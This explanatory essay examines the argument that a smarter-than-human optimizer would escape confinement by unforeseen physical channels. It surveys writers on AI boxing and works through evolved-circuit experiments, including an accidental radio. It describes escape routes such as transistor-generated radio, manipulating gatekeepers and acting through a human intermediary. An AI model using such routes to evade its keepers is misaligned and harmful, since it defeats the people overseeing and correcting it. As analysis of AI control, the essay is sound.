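# The unforeseen-channels argument against confining a smarter optimizer

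## What is the argument that a smarter system will find a way out nobody thought of?

Confinement, or boxing, means running a system so that it can affect the outside world only through routes its keepers have chosen. A computer in a locked room, with no network connection and one screen that one person reads, is a simple case. Writers on AI safety have long discussed confinement as a way to get useful work out of a system that nobody yet trusts. Proponents of the unforeseen-channels argument object that a system much smarter than its keepers would escape by some physical or causal route that the keepers never considered and therefore never closed.

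In this debate, a channel is a causal path by which what happens inside the confined system changes something outside it, or the reverse. The screen in the locked room is a channel out, and the keyboard is a channel in. Each channel needs a carrier that moves along it, such as light, sound, heat, radio waves or electric current, and a receiver, which is whatever on the far side responds to the carrier in a way that matters. The noise of the computer's fan passes through the wall, but it makes no difference if nothing on the other side responds to it.

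The people who built the room reason about it using a model in which keystrokes go in, the processor computes and pixels light up. Like any model, it is incomplete. The actual machine also warms the air, draws a varying current from the wall socket and gives off faint radio waves as its circuits switch. An unlisted channel is one that exists in the world but not in the designers' model, so whether a channel is unlisted depends on who drew up the list. An engineer who knows about stray radio emission will list a channel that a less careful colleague misses on the same machine.

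The smarter system in the argument is an optimizer, meaning a process that searches many options for those that score best on some measure. Other optimizers include artificial evolution, which varies a population of designs and keeps the best scorers, and the training of a machine-learning model. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume that the system wants to escape. If the search reaches an option that uses an unlisted channel and scores well, the system will take it for the same reason it takes any other high-scoring option.

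### The premises and their sources

Assembled from the writers who have contributed to it, the argument has five premises:

1. A real device, together with its surroundings, has more causal paths between inside and outside than its designers' model contains.
2. A stronger optimizer searches more of those paths than a weaker one does.
3. At least one of the unlisted paths is good enough to do serious harm.
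4. The keepers cannot recognize that path in advance, so they cannot close it.
5. One failure may be enough, because the keepers may get no chance to correct it.

The conclusion is that people should not rely on confinement to hold a system much smarter than they are. In the weak version of the argument, people cannot be sure that confinement will work, but they can still use it as one safeguard among several. In the strong version, confinement will fail, so anyone who accepts this has little reason to try it.

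The least contentious premise is that real devices can do things their designers' models don't predict. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the extra 9 megatons alone were about 600 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the reaction, but it contributed a great deal. So a careful model by very able physicists can omit an enormous effect. The case is not evidence about search, though, because nothing in the bomb was looking for that reaction.

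The main source for the premises about search and recognition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. An agent is cognitively uncontainable to us in some domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. The best chess programs are uncontainable to a novice within the game, because the novice cannot imagine every move they might make. They are easily containable in the wider world, where the novice knows, for example, that they will not knock over the table.

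An agent is usually uncontainable in this way because it is smarter than we are. Yudkowsky calls the result Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move could play at least as well by making the moves they predicted. So a weaker player cannot, in general, predict the moves of a stronger one.

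A weaker player can predict some things about a stronger one. A novice who cannot foresee any of a program's moves can still predict that it will win and that all its moves will be legal. Confinement relies on predictions like the one about legal moves. The keepers of a box do not have to know what the system will do if they can say what it will never be able to do. The premise about recognition therefore depends on uncertainty about the limits of the box as well as on Vingean unpredictability.

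Yudkowsky illustrates this point with tic-tac-toe. The game is small enough to search exhaustively, so even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. But he adds that this holds only as long as the program cannot "modulate some transistors to form a wireless radio", escape onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face. Every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe, and he expects agents to be harder to contain in richer domains.

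The radio story is a thought experiment that depends on several steps. The program must control its transistors finely enough to send a signal. Some device within range must pick up the signal, be connected to the internet, and act on what it receives instead of discarding it as noise. Then the program needs money and a bystander willing to take a bribe. The transistor signal is an unlisted channel, while the bribe exploits ordinary human weakness through the internet. Most of the difficulty is with the receiver, and this is not addressed in the story.

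Yudkowsky also allows that a system less competent than humans overall could surprise them by searching a part of the space of options that they handle badly, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit that description. One example, described in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, is an evolved circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers. This is why blind processes like artificial evolution are relevant to an argument about superior intelligence.

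He reserves the name strong cognitive uncontainability for something harder to guard against. Here the agent knows facts that we lack, and uses them to form strategies that we would not recognize as successful even if we saw them beforehand. His example is a person of the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to that person. A drawing of an air conditioner, with no explanation and no working model, would not, because the person does not know the facts that make it work. (Strong uncontainability, a property of the agent, should be kept apart from the strong claim, which is a prediction about the box.)

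The distinction changes what the keepers could do about their ignorance. If they have merely overlooked a channel, more reviewers and more time will help, since anyone who thinks of the channel will see that it is a problem. Brainstorming would not have helped people in the 11th century anticipate an air conditioner, because they would not have recognized it as a way to cool air even with the design in front of them. How far the comparison applies to a confined system depends on whether today's engineers are as ignorant about a computer in a room as people in the 11th century were about refrigeration, and on whether the system could learn the missing facts by thought alone. The example doesn't settle either question, because the makers of air conditioners had centuries of experiments behind them.

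The premise that one failure may be enough comes from the people most worried about extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defends it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025). He compares the problem to computer security and argues that we get no retries with superintelligence. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for a reading group on the subject, quotes two people who do expect retries. Brian Clegg, a science writer, thinks people have not given enough thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that feeds the machine. Kevin Kelly, a technology journalist, expects engineers to respond to a machine's mistakes as they always have, by changing its programming and carrying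 on.

Both replies assume that somebody notices in time. If the system has copied itself to other machines before anyone realizes it is out, cutting the power to the original won't stop the copies. However, an unlisted channel does not always allow an escape. A path that carries a faint signal for a few seconds is a failure of confinement, but the keepers might detect, study and fix it. The "may" in the premise therefore matters, because the keepers' chance of a second attempt depends on how much the first leak lets through.

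### Unlisted channels and clever uses of listed ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the radio example to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides boxing into physical containment, which limits how a system can act on its surroundings, and informational containment, which limits what information flows in and out. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists his methods in a table and describes both kinds of containment as limiting the system's sensors and actuators (the parts through which it acts). But people can only limit the actuators they know about, and they could miss a set of transistors that can double as a transmitter.

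John Danaher, summarizing Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writes that a system could generate radio waves by shuffling electrons around inside its processors, so the physical box would need to block radio too. A Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting material that keeps radio waves in or out, might work. Danaher reports that Bostrom is not very critical of physical containment at this stage, but worries that it may have subtle vulnerabilities and may lull people into a false sense of security. To illustrate the point, Danaher asks how many of his readers had thought of radio before he mentioned it.

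The question is a good one, but it supports only the weak claim. Once someone has named radio, the builders can add it to the list and buy a Faraday cage. The example shows that past lists have been incomplete, so it is reasonable to suspect that the current one is too. It is much weaker evidence that whatever is missing will let the system out. Bostrom also considers surrounding the box with detectors that would catch, for instance, an attempt at radio communication, and he allows that an advanced system might get around them in some unanticipated way. This applies the same argument to the detectors.

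Bostrom doubts informational containment for another reason. In the most extreme form of this containment, the system would exchange text with a human over a teletype and answer only yes or no. The keepers installed the teletype themselves, so it isn't an unforeseen channel, but a clever system might manipulate the person reading it. Bostrom thinks any contact with a human compromises the isolation, and that a perfectly isolated system is virtually impossible.

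Persuading a guard is a clever use of a listed channel, so it should not count as evidence for a claim about unlisted ones. The two need different defences. Training readers to resist persuasion, for example, would not block radio signals. The usual evidence for persuasion is a role-play that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which he played a confined AI and tried over online chat to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. According to The Spectator, he had two hours and nothing of value to offer, and the gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous. Some of them let him out anyway. A handful of games between humans is weak evidence about persuasion by machines, and it is no evidence that a machine could find an unlisted physical channel.

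Bostrom had already worked on a version of the problem in which conversation is the only route left. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed an oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky won three of five attempts, and calls social engineering, the manipulation of people, the oracle's most dangerous tool.

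Armstrong worries much less about the physical box. It could be a Faraday cage holding inert gas or a vacuum, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper could set off and enclosed in a concrete bunker. The system would have no limbs and little or no control over anything with moving parts. Armstrong sees no real limit to how many such measures a cautious developer could add, and he regards their effects as well understood. He thinks a well-designed physical box would leave social engineering as the only way out. He therefore flatly rejects the strong claim for unlisted physical channels, even though he takes the danger of superintelligence seriously.

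He also explains why he prefers crude barriers. A system might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs." A lock with software and a light sensor has a great many possible states, most of which its designers' model leaves out, whereas a concrete wall has few that matter. Builders therefore partly choose how far a device differs from their model of it, and a proponent of the argument cannot assume that the gap is equally wide for every box.

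*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also contains an example that falls between the two categories, in which the keepers know about a channel but not how much information reaches the oracle through it. They have to ask the oracle questions, and the questions carry information about the keepers and their world. How much they reveal depends on how well the reader can work out what produced them. A superintelligence would be better at this than we are, so we cannot measure how much we have told it. Armstrong considers the potential for undetected giveaways immense.

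Yudkowsky and Soares now rely almost entirely on channels that people can list in advance. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is not that hard to keep an AI from affecting the world. Developers could bury the hardware under a dozen meters of concrete and forbid all visits, but the system would then be useless as well as safe. People build these systems to cure diseases and invent technology, and any route by which an invention gets out is also a route for harm. If the system may speak only to one person, Alice, and is supposed to produce through her technology no human could have devised, she will carry out many steps she does not understand. The system can then, in effect, act on the world through her.

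They distinguish this from the idea that the system would hypnotize the guard. They think a smart enough system probably could manipulate Alice, but the problem would remain if it never tried, because her job is to do as it suggests. They also consider the whole subject rather dated, since AI companies connect their systems to the internet and let them run arbitrary code. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reports the pair's view that people would also unknowingly provide an escape route from a data center buried in a vault with no network connection.

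So the best-known pessimists about boxing defend a strong claim only about useful boxes. They argue that making a box more useful makes it less safe, which does not depend on hidden physics. Bloom and Multicore report a more general claim in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum, that people do not expect a box to hold an artificial general intelligence for long. Readers who meet the radio story alongside the Alice story can easily think that each supports the other, but someone who accepts everything about Alice could still believe that a well-built box has no unlisted channels worth worrying about.

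### What the odds depend on

How strongly the unlisted channels support either claim depends partly on how many there are and how likely each is to be usable. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a box has 40 unlisted candidate channels, each with a 1% chance of being usable, meaning that the system can find the channel, drive it and do serious harm through it. Suppose also that the candidates are independent, so finding that one is useless doesn't change the odds for the rest. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.99^40, or about 0.67, which leaves a 33% chance that at least one works. If each candidate has only a 0.1% chance, the same calculation gives about 4%.

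If each of n candidate channels independently has probability p of being usable, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends mainly on np, the expected number of usable channels.

| Unlisted candidates | 0.1% each | 1% each | 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 400 | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |

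The weak claim requires only a small chance of failure from this table. If the harm is extinction, a 4% chance is reason enough not to rely on the box alone. The strong claim requires a much higher chance, and reaching 95% would take 40 candidates that are each about 7% likely to work, or 299 candidates at 1% each.

The 1% is the product of several probabilities. For example, there might be a one-in-two chance that a given effect reaches the outside, a one-in-five chance that it meets a receiver there, a one-in-five chance that it matters once received, and a one-in-two chance that the system discovers it. A smarter system is better at discovery. If it discovers everything, the last factor rises from one half to one, each candidate's chance of being usable doubles to 2%, and the chance of at least one usable channel rises from 33% to 55%. More intelligence adds nothing after that, because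 the system has already found every channel that exists.

A proponent can answer this ceiling by arguing that a more capable system might combine effects that are useless separately, and 40 effects make 780 pairs. It might also get more out of a poor receiver than a less capable system could. Greater intelligence could therefore raise the count and the other factors as well as the odds of discovery. But the 780 pairs are far from independent, because they all draw on the same 40 effects.

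The assumption of independence is as doubtful as the other two inputs. If each of the 40 candidate routes has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works can be anywhere from 1%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 40%, if no two can ever work at once. Suppose all 40 need a gap in the same metal enclosure, there is a 10% chance of such a gap, and each route has a 10% chance of working if the gap exists and no chance if it doesn't. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 10%, because nine times in ten the enclosure has no gap and every route fails.

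Shared causes can also help the system. If the keepers have one fact wrong, many routes might open at once, and a review that found none of them would then be less reassuring than it looked. The number of boxes matters along with the number of channels, since a single failure may be enough. Ten separately designed boxes, each with a 4% chance of failing, have a 34% chance of at least one failure. Ten copies of one design have a lower chance, because they would tend to share the same flaw.

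None of the three inputs is easy to estimate. Nobody can directly count the unlisted channels of a particular box, because counting a channel means listing it. Any estimate has to be indirect, based either on limits on what any kind of channel could carry or on cases in which someone ran an optimizer on real hardware and afterwards worked out which physical effects it had used.

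## What did the evolved circuits do that nobody had planned?

The fullest records of an optimizer running on real hardware come from the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Researchers there used artificial evolution to design small electronic circuits, scored every candidate on physical components, and then analyzed some of the winners to find out how they worked. Several depended on effects that no engineer would have designed in.

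### A chip that software can rewire

Unlike most chips, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has a circuit that can be changed after the chip leaves the factory. It holds a grid of small cells and many electronic switches, which determine what each cell computes and which neighboring cells supply its inputs. A computer sets the switches, and so changes the circuit, by writing a string of bits, called the configuration, into the chip's memory.

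Engineers treat the cells as logic gates, which take in 0s and 1s and put out a 0 or a 1, and they design circuits so that the cells' other physical behavior does not matter. This is called the digital abstraction. Physically, a cell is a few transistors that amplify a voltage so strongly that the output nearly always ends up fully high or fully low. This takes a few billionths of a second. Conventional designs usually include a clock, a regular pulse that holds signals back until the voltages have settled. Without a clock, and with outputs looping back into inputs, the same cells can oscillate, hover at in-between voltages and react to tiny differences in timing.

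A genetic algorithm is a simple kind of artificial evolution. It starts with a population of random bit strings and scores each one. To make the next generation, it copies the better scorers more often, sometimes splices two parents together, and flips a few bits at random. It selects strings by their scores alone, without any theory of why one beats another.

Researchers can score candidate circuits in a simulation or, in intrinsic evolution, build and score every candidate on real hardware. Layzell (1998) explains in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that a simulated circuit is easy to analyse because the simulator contains only the physics that somebody wrote into it. A real circuit can also use unequal delays between gates, the closeness of two components, or fluctuations on the power lines.

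Adrian Thompson, who ran the first experiments in evolving circuits on an FPGA, wanted evolution to exploit the semiconductor physics of the chip. He had already argued in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* that this could produce much more powerful control circuits. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) added that dropping the constraints that keep human design manageable has drawbacks, and that robustness to noise and faults then becomes a problem. The Sussex group therefore expected evolution to use physics that designers ignore, but did not know which effects it would use.

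### Telling two tones apart

The best-known of these circuits is a tone discriminator, which Thompson presented in 1996 in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. It received a square wave, a voltage that jumps between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and was supposed to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson evolved circuits in a 10 × 10 corner of a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 × 64 cells. Each of the 100 cells took 18 bits to configure, so a candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits. No configuration could damage the chip, so he could load any string without checking it first.

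Thompson did not allow the circuits a clock, which would have let them count ticks during each wave, or a resistor and a capacitor, which together charge at a known rate. Either would have made the task easy. Each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, while the waves lasted 0.1 or 1 millisecond, about 100,000 times longer. This was a bit like timing an hour with parts that each finish moving within a few hundredths of a second. Many people thought the task could not be done.

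Each generation had 50 strings. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 places went to offspring with an average of 2.7 flipped bits each. To score a string, a computer loaded it onto the chip and fed in ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. A separate analog circuit added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was the difference between the average for the 1 kHz bursts and the average for the 10 kHz bursts, regardless of which was higher.

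Thompson had to adjust this measure because small measurement errors gave a slightly positive score to circuits that merely passed their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. He scaled the two averages so that these circuits scored zero. His earlier experiments, which only checked whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, had failed because the search needed a score that rose with very small improvements.

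Each trial took five seconds, so 50 trials a generation for 5,000 generations, or 250,000 trials, amounted to about two weeks of testing. Thompson reports that the whole run took two to three weeks. The search tested a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^542 possible strings of 1,800 bits. Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output pin throughout and photographed the best circuit's output.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
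|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with odd waveforms | Mostly low, with odd waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low, apart from rare spikes | High, apart from rare spikes |
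| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

The tidy behavior at generation 1,100 disappeared, and by generation 2,800 the output had reversed, giving a low voltage for the tone that used to give a high one. Thompson writes that some of the intermediate waveforms would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 220 the output already contained a ripple faster than the chip's maximum rate for logic. He concluded that the chip's logic gates were working as parts of a continuous-time analog system rather than doing logic.

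### The cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then worked out which parts of the final circuit mattered. He first traced every wired path that ended at the output and discarded everything else, which removed about half the cells and wires. He also ran a test that did not rely on the wiring diagram. A program clamped the output of a randomly chosen cell to a constant 0 or 1 and measured the circuit's performance again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell, and otherwise it left the clamp on. Repeating this built up the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. The program missed a few cells whose effect was very weak, and Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the rare spikes caused by clamping them.

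Thompson could not clamp 32 of the cells without harming the circuit's performance. The first method had excluded some of these cells, which had no wired path to the output. They must have influenced the rest of the circuit in some other way, probably through a very local interaction with their immediate neighbors. Thompson suggested coupling through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling as possible mechanisms, but he had not measured either.

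Thompson counted 32 cells in the circuit and described most of the effects of the unwired ones as slight. Clamping one of the unwired cells in the top-left corner added some unwanted pulses to the output or delayed its response a little. Only the one in the bottom-right corner degraded the circuit severely, and that cell also had two active connections routed through it, although nothing used the output of its own logic. Popular accounts make the circuit sound stranger. In *On the Origin of Circuits*, sowbug (2012) reports that the chip used 37 gates, that five of them had no connection to the rest, and that disabling any one of the five left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart.

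By 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, had explained some of how the circuit worked. They first drew it as though its cells were ordinary gates. In that diagram, whenever the input went high, every feedback loop in the two main parts of the circuit locked into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and the loop that produced the output settled as well. The input then stayed high for 50 microseconds if the tone was 10 kHz, or 500 if it was 1 kHz, and nothing switched during that time. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output took the right value. Something must have registered how long the input had been high, even though none of the logic was switching.

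They doubted this at first and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell back to its resting level while the input was high. They brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time and saw none of them change. They also built a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe from outside, and it found none. These tests ruled out circulating pulses and beats between fast oscillations. They also ruled out heat building up in the chip, and metastability, in which a gate's output hovers between 0 and 1. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate small chips reproduced the behavior.

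The researchers could follow the rest of the mechanism. When the input fell, one part of the circuit began to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depended on how long the input had been high. The other two parts turned this difference into a steady output. The process depended on the exact delays along the connections between the parts, and all the unwired cells lay on or right beside those connections. Changing the delays in a simulation of this stage had much the same effect as clamping the unwired cells, so those cells were fine-tuning the delays.

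They concluded that the circuit was very unlikely to run well for months and then suddenly go wrong, because the whole circuit returned to the same state every time the input went high. But they never identified what kept time in the chip. They guessed that it was an unknown parasitic capacitance, a place where the chip stores charge though nobody designed it to, which slowly charged or discharged while the input was high. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, also say only that the timing relied on a subtle analog property, "possibly parasitic capacitance".

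### Heat and a move across the chip

The circuit was sensitive to temperature, as one would expect of a circuit that keeps time by a physical accident. During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When the chip was hot, the output occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone. When it was cold, the output briefly jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit worked perfectly within the 10-degree range in which it had evolved.

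The circuit also handled frequencies that evolution had never tested. At about 31°C, its output was steadily high for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for those below 1.6 kHz, so both training tones were well within the ranges that gave a steady output.

Thompson expected the circuit to depend on the particular patch of silicon where it had evolved, since no two patches are exactly alike. He loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 area of the same chip, and the score of the previous best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. The same thing happened when he moved the new population back.

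Most summaries make the effect sound more severe than these figures do. Layzell wrote that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip, though a small number of further generations restored it. A 7% drop is a fault in a circuit that has to be right every time, but it is far from total failure. Thompson and Layzell found that performance was worse on a second chip of the same type.

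### The oscilloscope that became part of a circuit

An FPGA is hard to study because nobody can touch a probe to its inner parts. To get around this, Layzell built the Evolvable Motherboard, a board of about 1,500 programmable switches into which he could plug transistors or other components. He could measure almost every point in the circuit. The switches allowed about 10^420 possible circuits.

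One of his first tasks was a NOT gate, which outputs high when its input is low and low when its input is high. He limited the circuits to two transistors. Nothing useful appeared for about 2,000 generations, and then the population went from a barely working gate to a nearly perfect one within roughly 50.

The winning circuit did not use the 0-volt line. A NOT gate has to pull its output down to 0 volts, so according to its diagram the circuit should not have worked. Layzell found that the missing connection ran through the oscilloscope he had attached to watch the output. An oscilloscope lets a very small current through, like a resistor of 10 million ohms, and this was enough for the gate to work. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirmed the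 explanation.

When Layzell swapped in other transistor boards, the gate scored almost the same, so, unlike the tone discriminator, it did not rely on the quirks of particular parts. It did need the oscilloscope. Current can flow through an instrument connected to a circuit, but Layzell had left the oscilloscope out of his picture of the circuit because he thought of it as measuring equipment.

### Oscillators and an accidental radio

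Layzell then used the motherboard for a harder task, which led to the evolved radio. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady alternating signal. A conventional oscillator sets its frequency with a capacitor. Large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so he wanted to see whether evolution could produce an oscillator without them, with ten transistors available.

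Transistors oscillate only when the voltages around them are just right, which almost never happens by chance. Layzell's first attempts rewarded only the frequency and strength of a real oscillation, and they failed because the starting circuits had no oscillation to reward. So he switched to rewarding output strength alone, even if the signal was noise.

The score had two parts. The first was the average strength of the output. The second applied only when the measured frequency was above 60 Hz, and it grew as the frequency approached the 25 kHz target. Multiplying this second part by the ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency in 20 samples favored a steady frequency. The samples were 100 microseconds apart, so the measurement covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

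Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of 25 kHz and at least 100 millivolts strong. Bird and Layzell describe them as the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies. The circuits were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation failed to oscillate even when it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

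Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On the oscilloscope their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency jumped around. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs.

The scoring rule permitted this in two ways. It rewarded a strong output whatever its source, so a good amplifier earned points even if the circuit generated no signal itself. Some of the radio signals also kept a stable enough frequency for 2 milliseconds to earn points on the second part of the score, though a longer measurement might have revealed the drift. The frequency meter could not detect signals weaker than about 10 millivolts, and the circuits' output was just strong enough to register.

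Layzell included the rule's 60 Hz cutoff so that hum from the mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain, would not count as oscillation. He had therefore anticipated and blocked one stray signal from the surroundings, but he had not considered radio noise from the computers.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because the signal is so weak. The copper tracks of the motherboard's printed circuit served as the aerial, and the input was an open programmable switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also reacted to people. Their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near, stayed up as long as the person remained, and fell if the person touched something earthed.

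Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) has helped to spread a simpler story, in which a circuit reached its target frequency by passing hum from a nearby computer straight to the oscilloscope. In the paper, the circuits amplified the signal, their frequency wandered, and the scores came from a separate frequency meter, not the oscilloscope. The story also tends to omit the ten runs that produced real oscillators. Layzell told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor" when he understood what had happened.

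Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering on the mains, so the disturbance that reached the circuit must have been tiny. When the researchers loaded a circuit onto the motherboard again, it worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if they set the switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only one order of switching produced. The disturbance may have wiped that out, although they did not prove it.

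### An ear grown in a dish

Bird and Layzell thought the radio was only the second device ever to build itself a new kind of sensor. Gordon Pask demonstrated the first in 1958. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Thin threads of iron grew where the most current flowed, and threads that carried none dissolved again. Since iron conducts better than the solution, each thread tended to draw more current as it formed, and the threads competed for it.

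Pask connected some electrodes to an output and rewarded behavior he liked by allowing the dish more current. The extra current let more threads grow but did not determine their form. The threads were sensitive to temperature, chemistry, vibration and magnetic fields, so any of these could affect which structures survived. In about half a day he trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew one dish that detected magnetism and another that responded to acidity.

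Bird and Layzell think this requires some features that the two devices shared. Both were physical, and both were made of parts that had no fixed job and responded to many influences around them. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot do the same because its author has to decide in advance which influences exist and how they affect the sensor, so the search can only choose among those. Unlike the Sussex experimenters, Pask steered the process by hand and wanted his dish to become an ear, so he at least knew what kind of sensor he was growing.

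### Repeating the work on modern chips

Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 family, which included Thompson's chip, shortly after his main experiments. The family was unusual because the function of every configuration bit was public. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) say its withdrawal halted this kind of research, because manufacturers stopped documenting their formats and began encrypting them. Work resumed after outsiders reverse-engineered and published the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

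Whitley and colleagues first tested how alike four iCE40 chips were by loading the same hand-designed oscillating ring of cells onto each. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6% between chips that are supposed to be identical. Then they evolved a pulse oscillator, following one of Thompson's earlier tasks, with a score based on how many pulses a microcontroller counted in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score even though its pulses were irregular, because the score ignored their spacing. Repeated measurements of that circuit differed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

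The circuit was also fragile. On two of three other chips it gave no output at all, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different signal strength. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output died. In a refrigerator at 7°C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, then began to work as the chip warmed up. Whitley and colleagues had not yet repeated the tone discriminator, which takes far longer to evolve.

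The following year, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported that other researchers had replicated Thompson's experiment by evolving a tone discriminator on an iCE40, so success at the task does not depend on the old Xilinx chip. A good score doesn't show whether the new circuit keeps time by the same effect as Thompson's. Investigating how Thompson's circuit kept time took a further study, which still did not identify the timekeeper.

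A large part of the team's achievement was reconfiguring the chip over 130 times faster than earlier methods allowed. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, note that one experiment can need 250,000 reconfigurations. Loading alone would take about ten days at the 3.5 seconds per upload that Whitley and colleagues needed.

### Evolving circuits that travel

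Thompson thought the fragility could probably be fixed. His circuit worked across the whole range of temperatures it had experienced during evolution, and its descendants adapted to a new patch of silicon within 100 generations. So he planned to test every candidate at once on about ten nominally identical chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and run at varying supply voltages. A circuit that exploited a peculiarity of one chip would score badly on the others. He was not certain this would work, because no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions.

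Thompson later built equipment he called the Evolvatron. Whitley and colleagues describe it as an artificial environment that exposed circuits to a range of controlled pressures while they evolved, and they trace it to Thompson's *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). Thompson and Layzell returned to the subject in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Later researchers took a similar approach with a chip made of programmable transistors, and evolved circuits that worked correctly in several areas of it.

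Another way is to evolve the circuit again when conditions change. Tech Briefs describes a scheme that restarts evolution whenever a temperature change pushes a circuit's error over a set limit, and stops it once the error is acceptable. Its developers demonstrated the scheme in simulation and on real transistor arrays.

One of Layzell's evolved NOT gates used eight of the ten available transistors, and unplugging any one of those eight made it fail. But when he removed any single transistor and tested the whole population of 50 circuits, at least one still scored above 75% of the maximum. The same was true for almost every pair. He suggested that a manufacturer might get around the differences between devices by shipping a population of circuits and letting each device use whichever works best on it.

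He was less sure that testing on many chips was a good idea. It seemed to him the only practical way to get circuits that would work on any copy of a chip over a wide range of temperatures. But it would also prevent evolution from using physical effects that exist on only one chip. Since he believed that many useful effects were still undiscovered, he wondered whether the constraint was too limiting.

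## Do the evolved circuits tell us anything about a confined AI?

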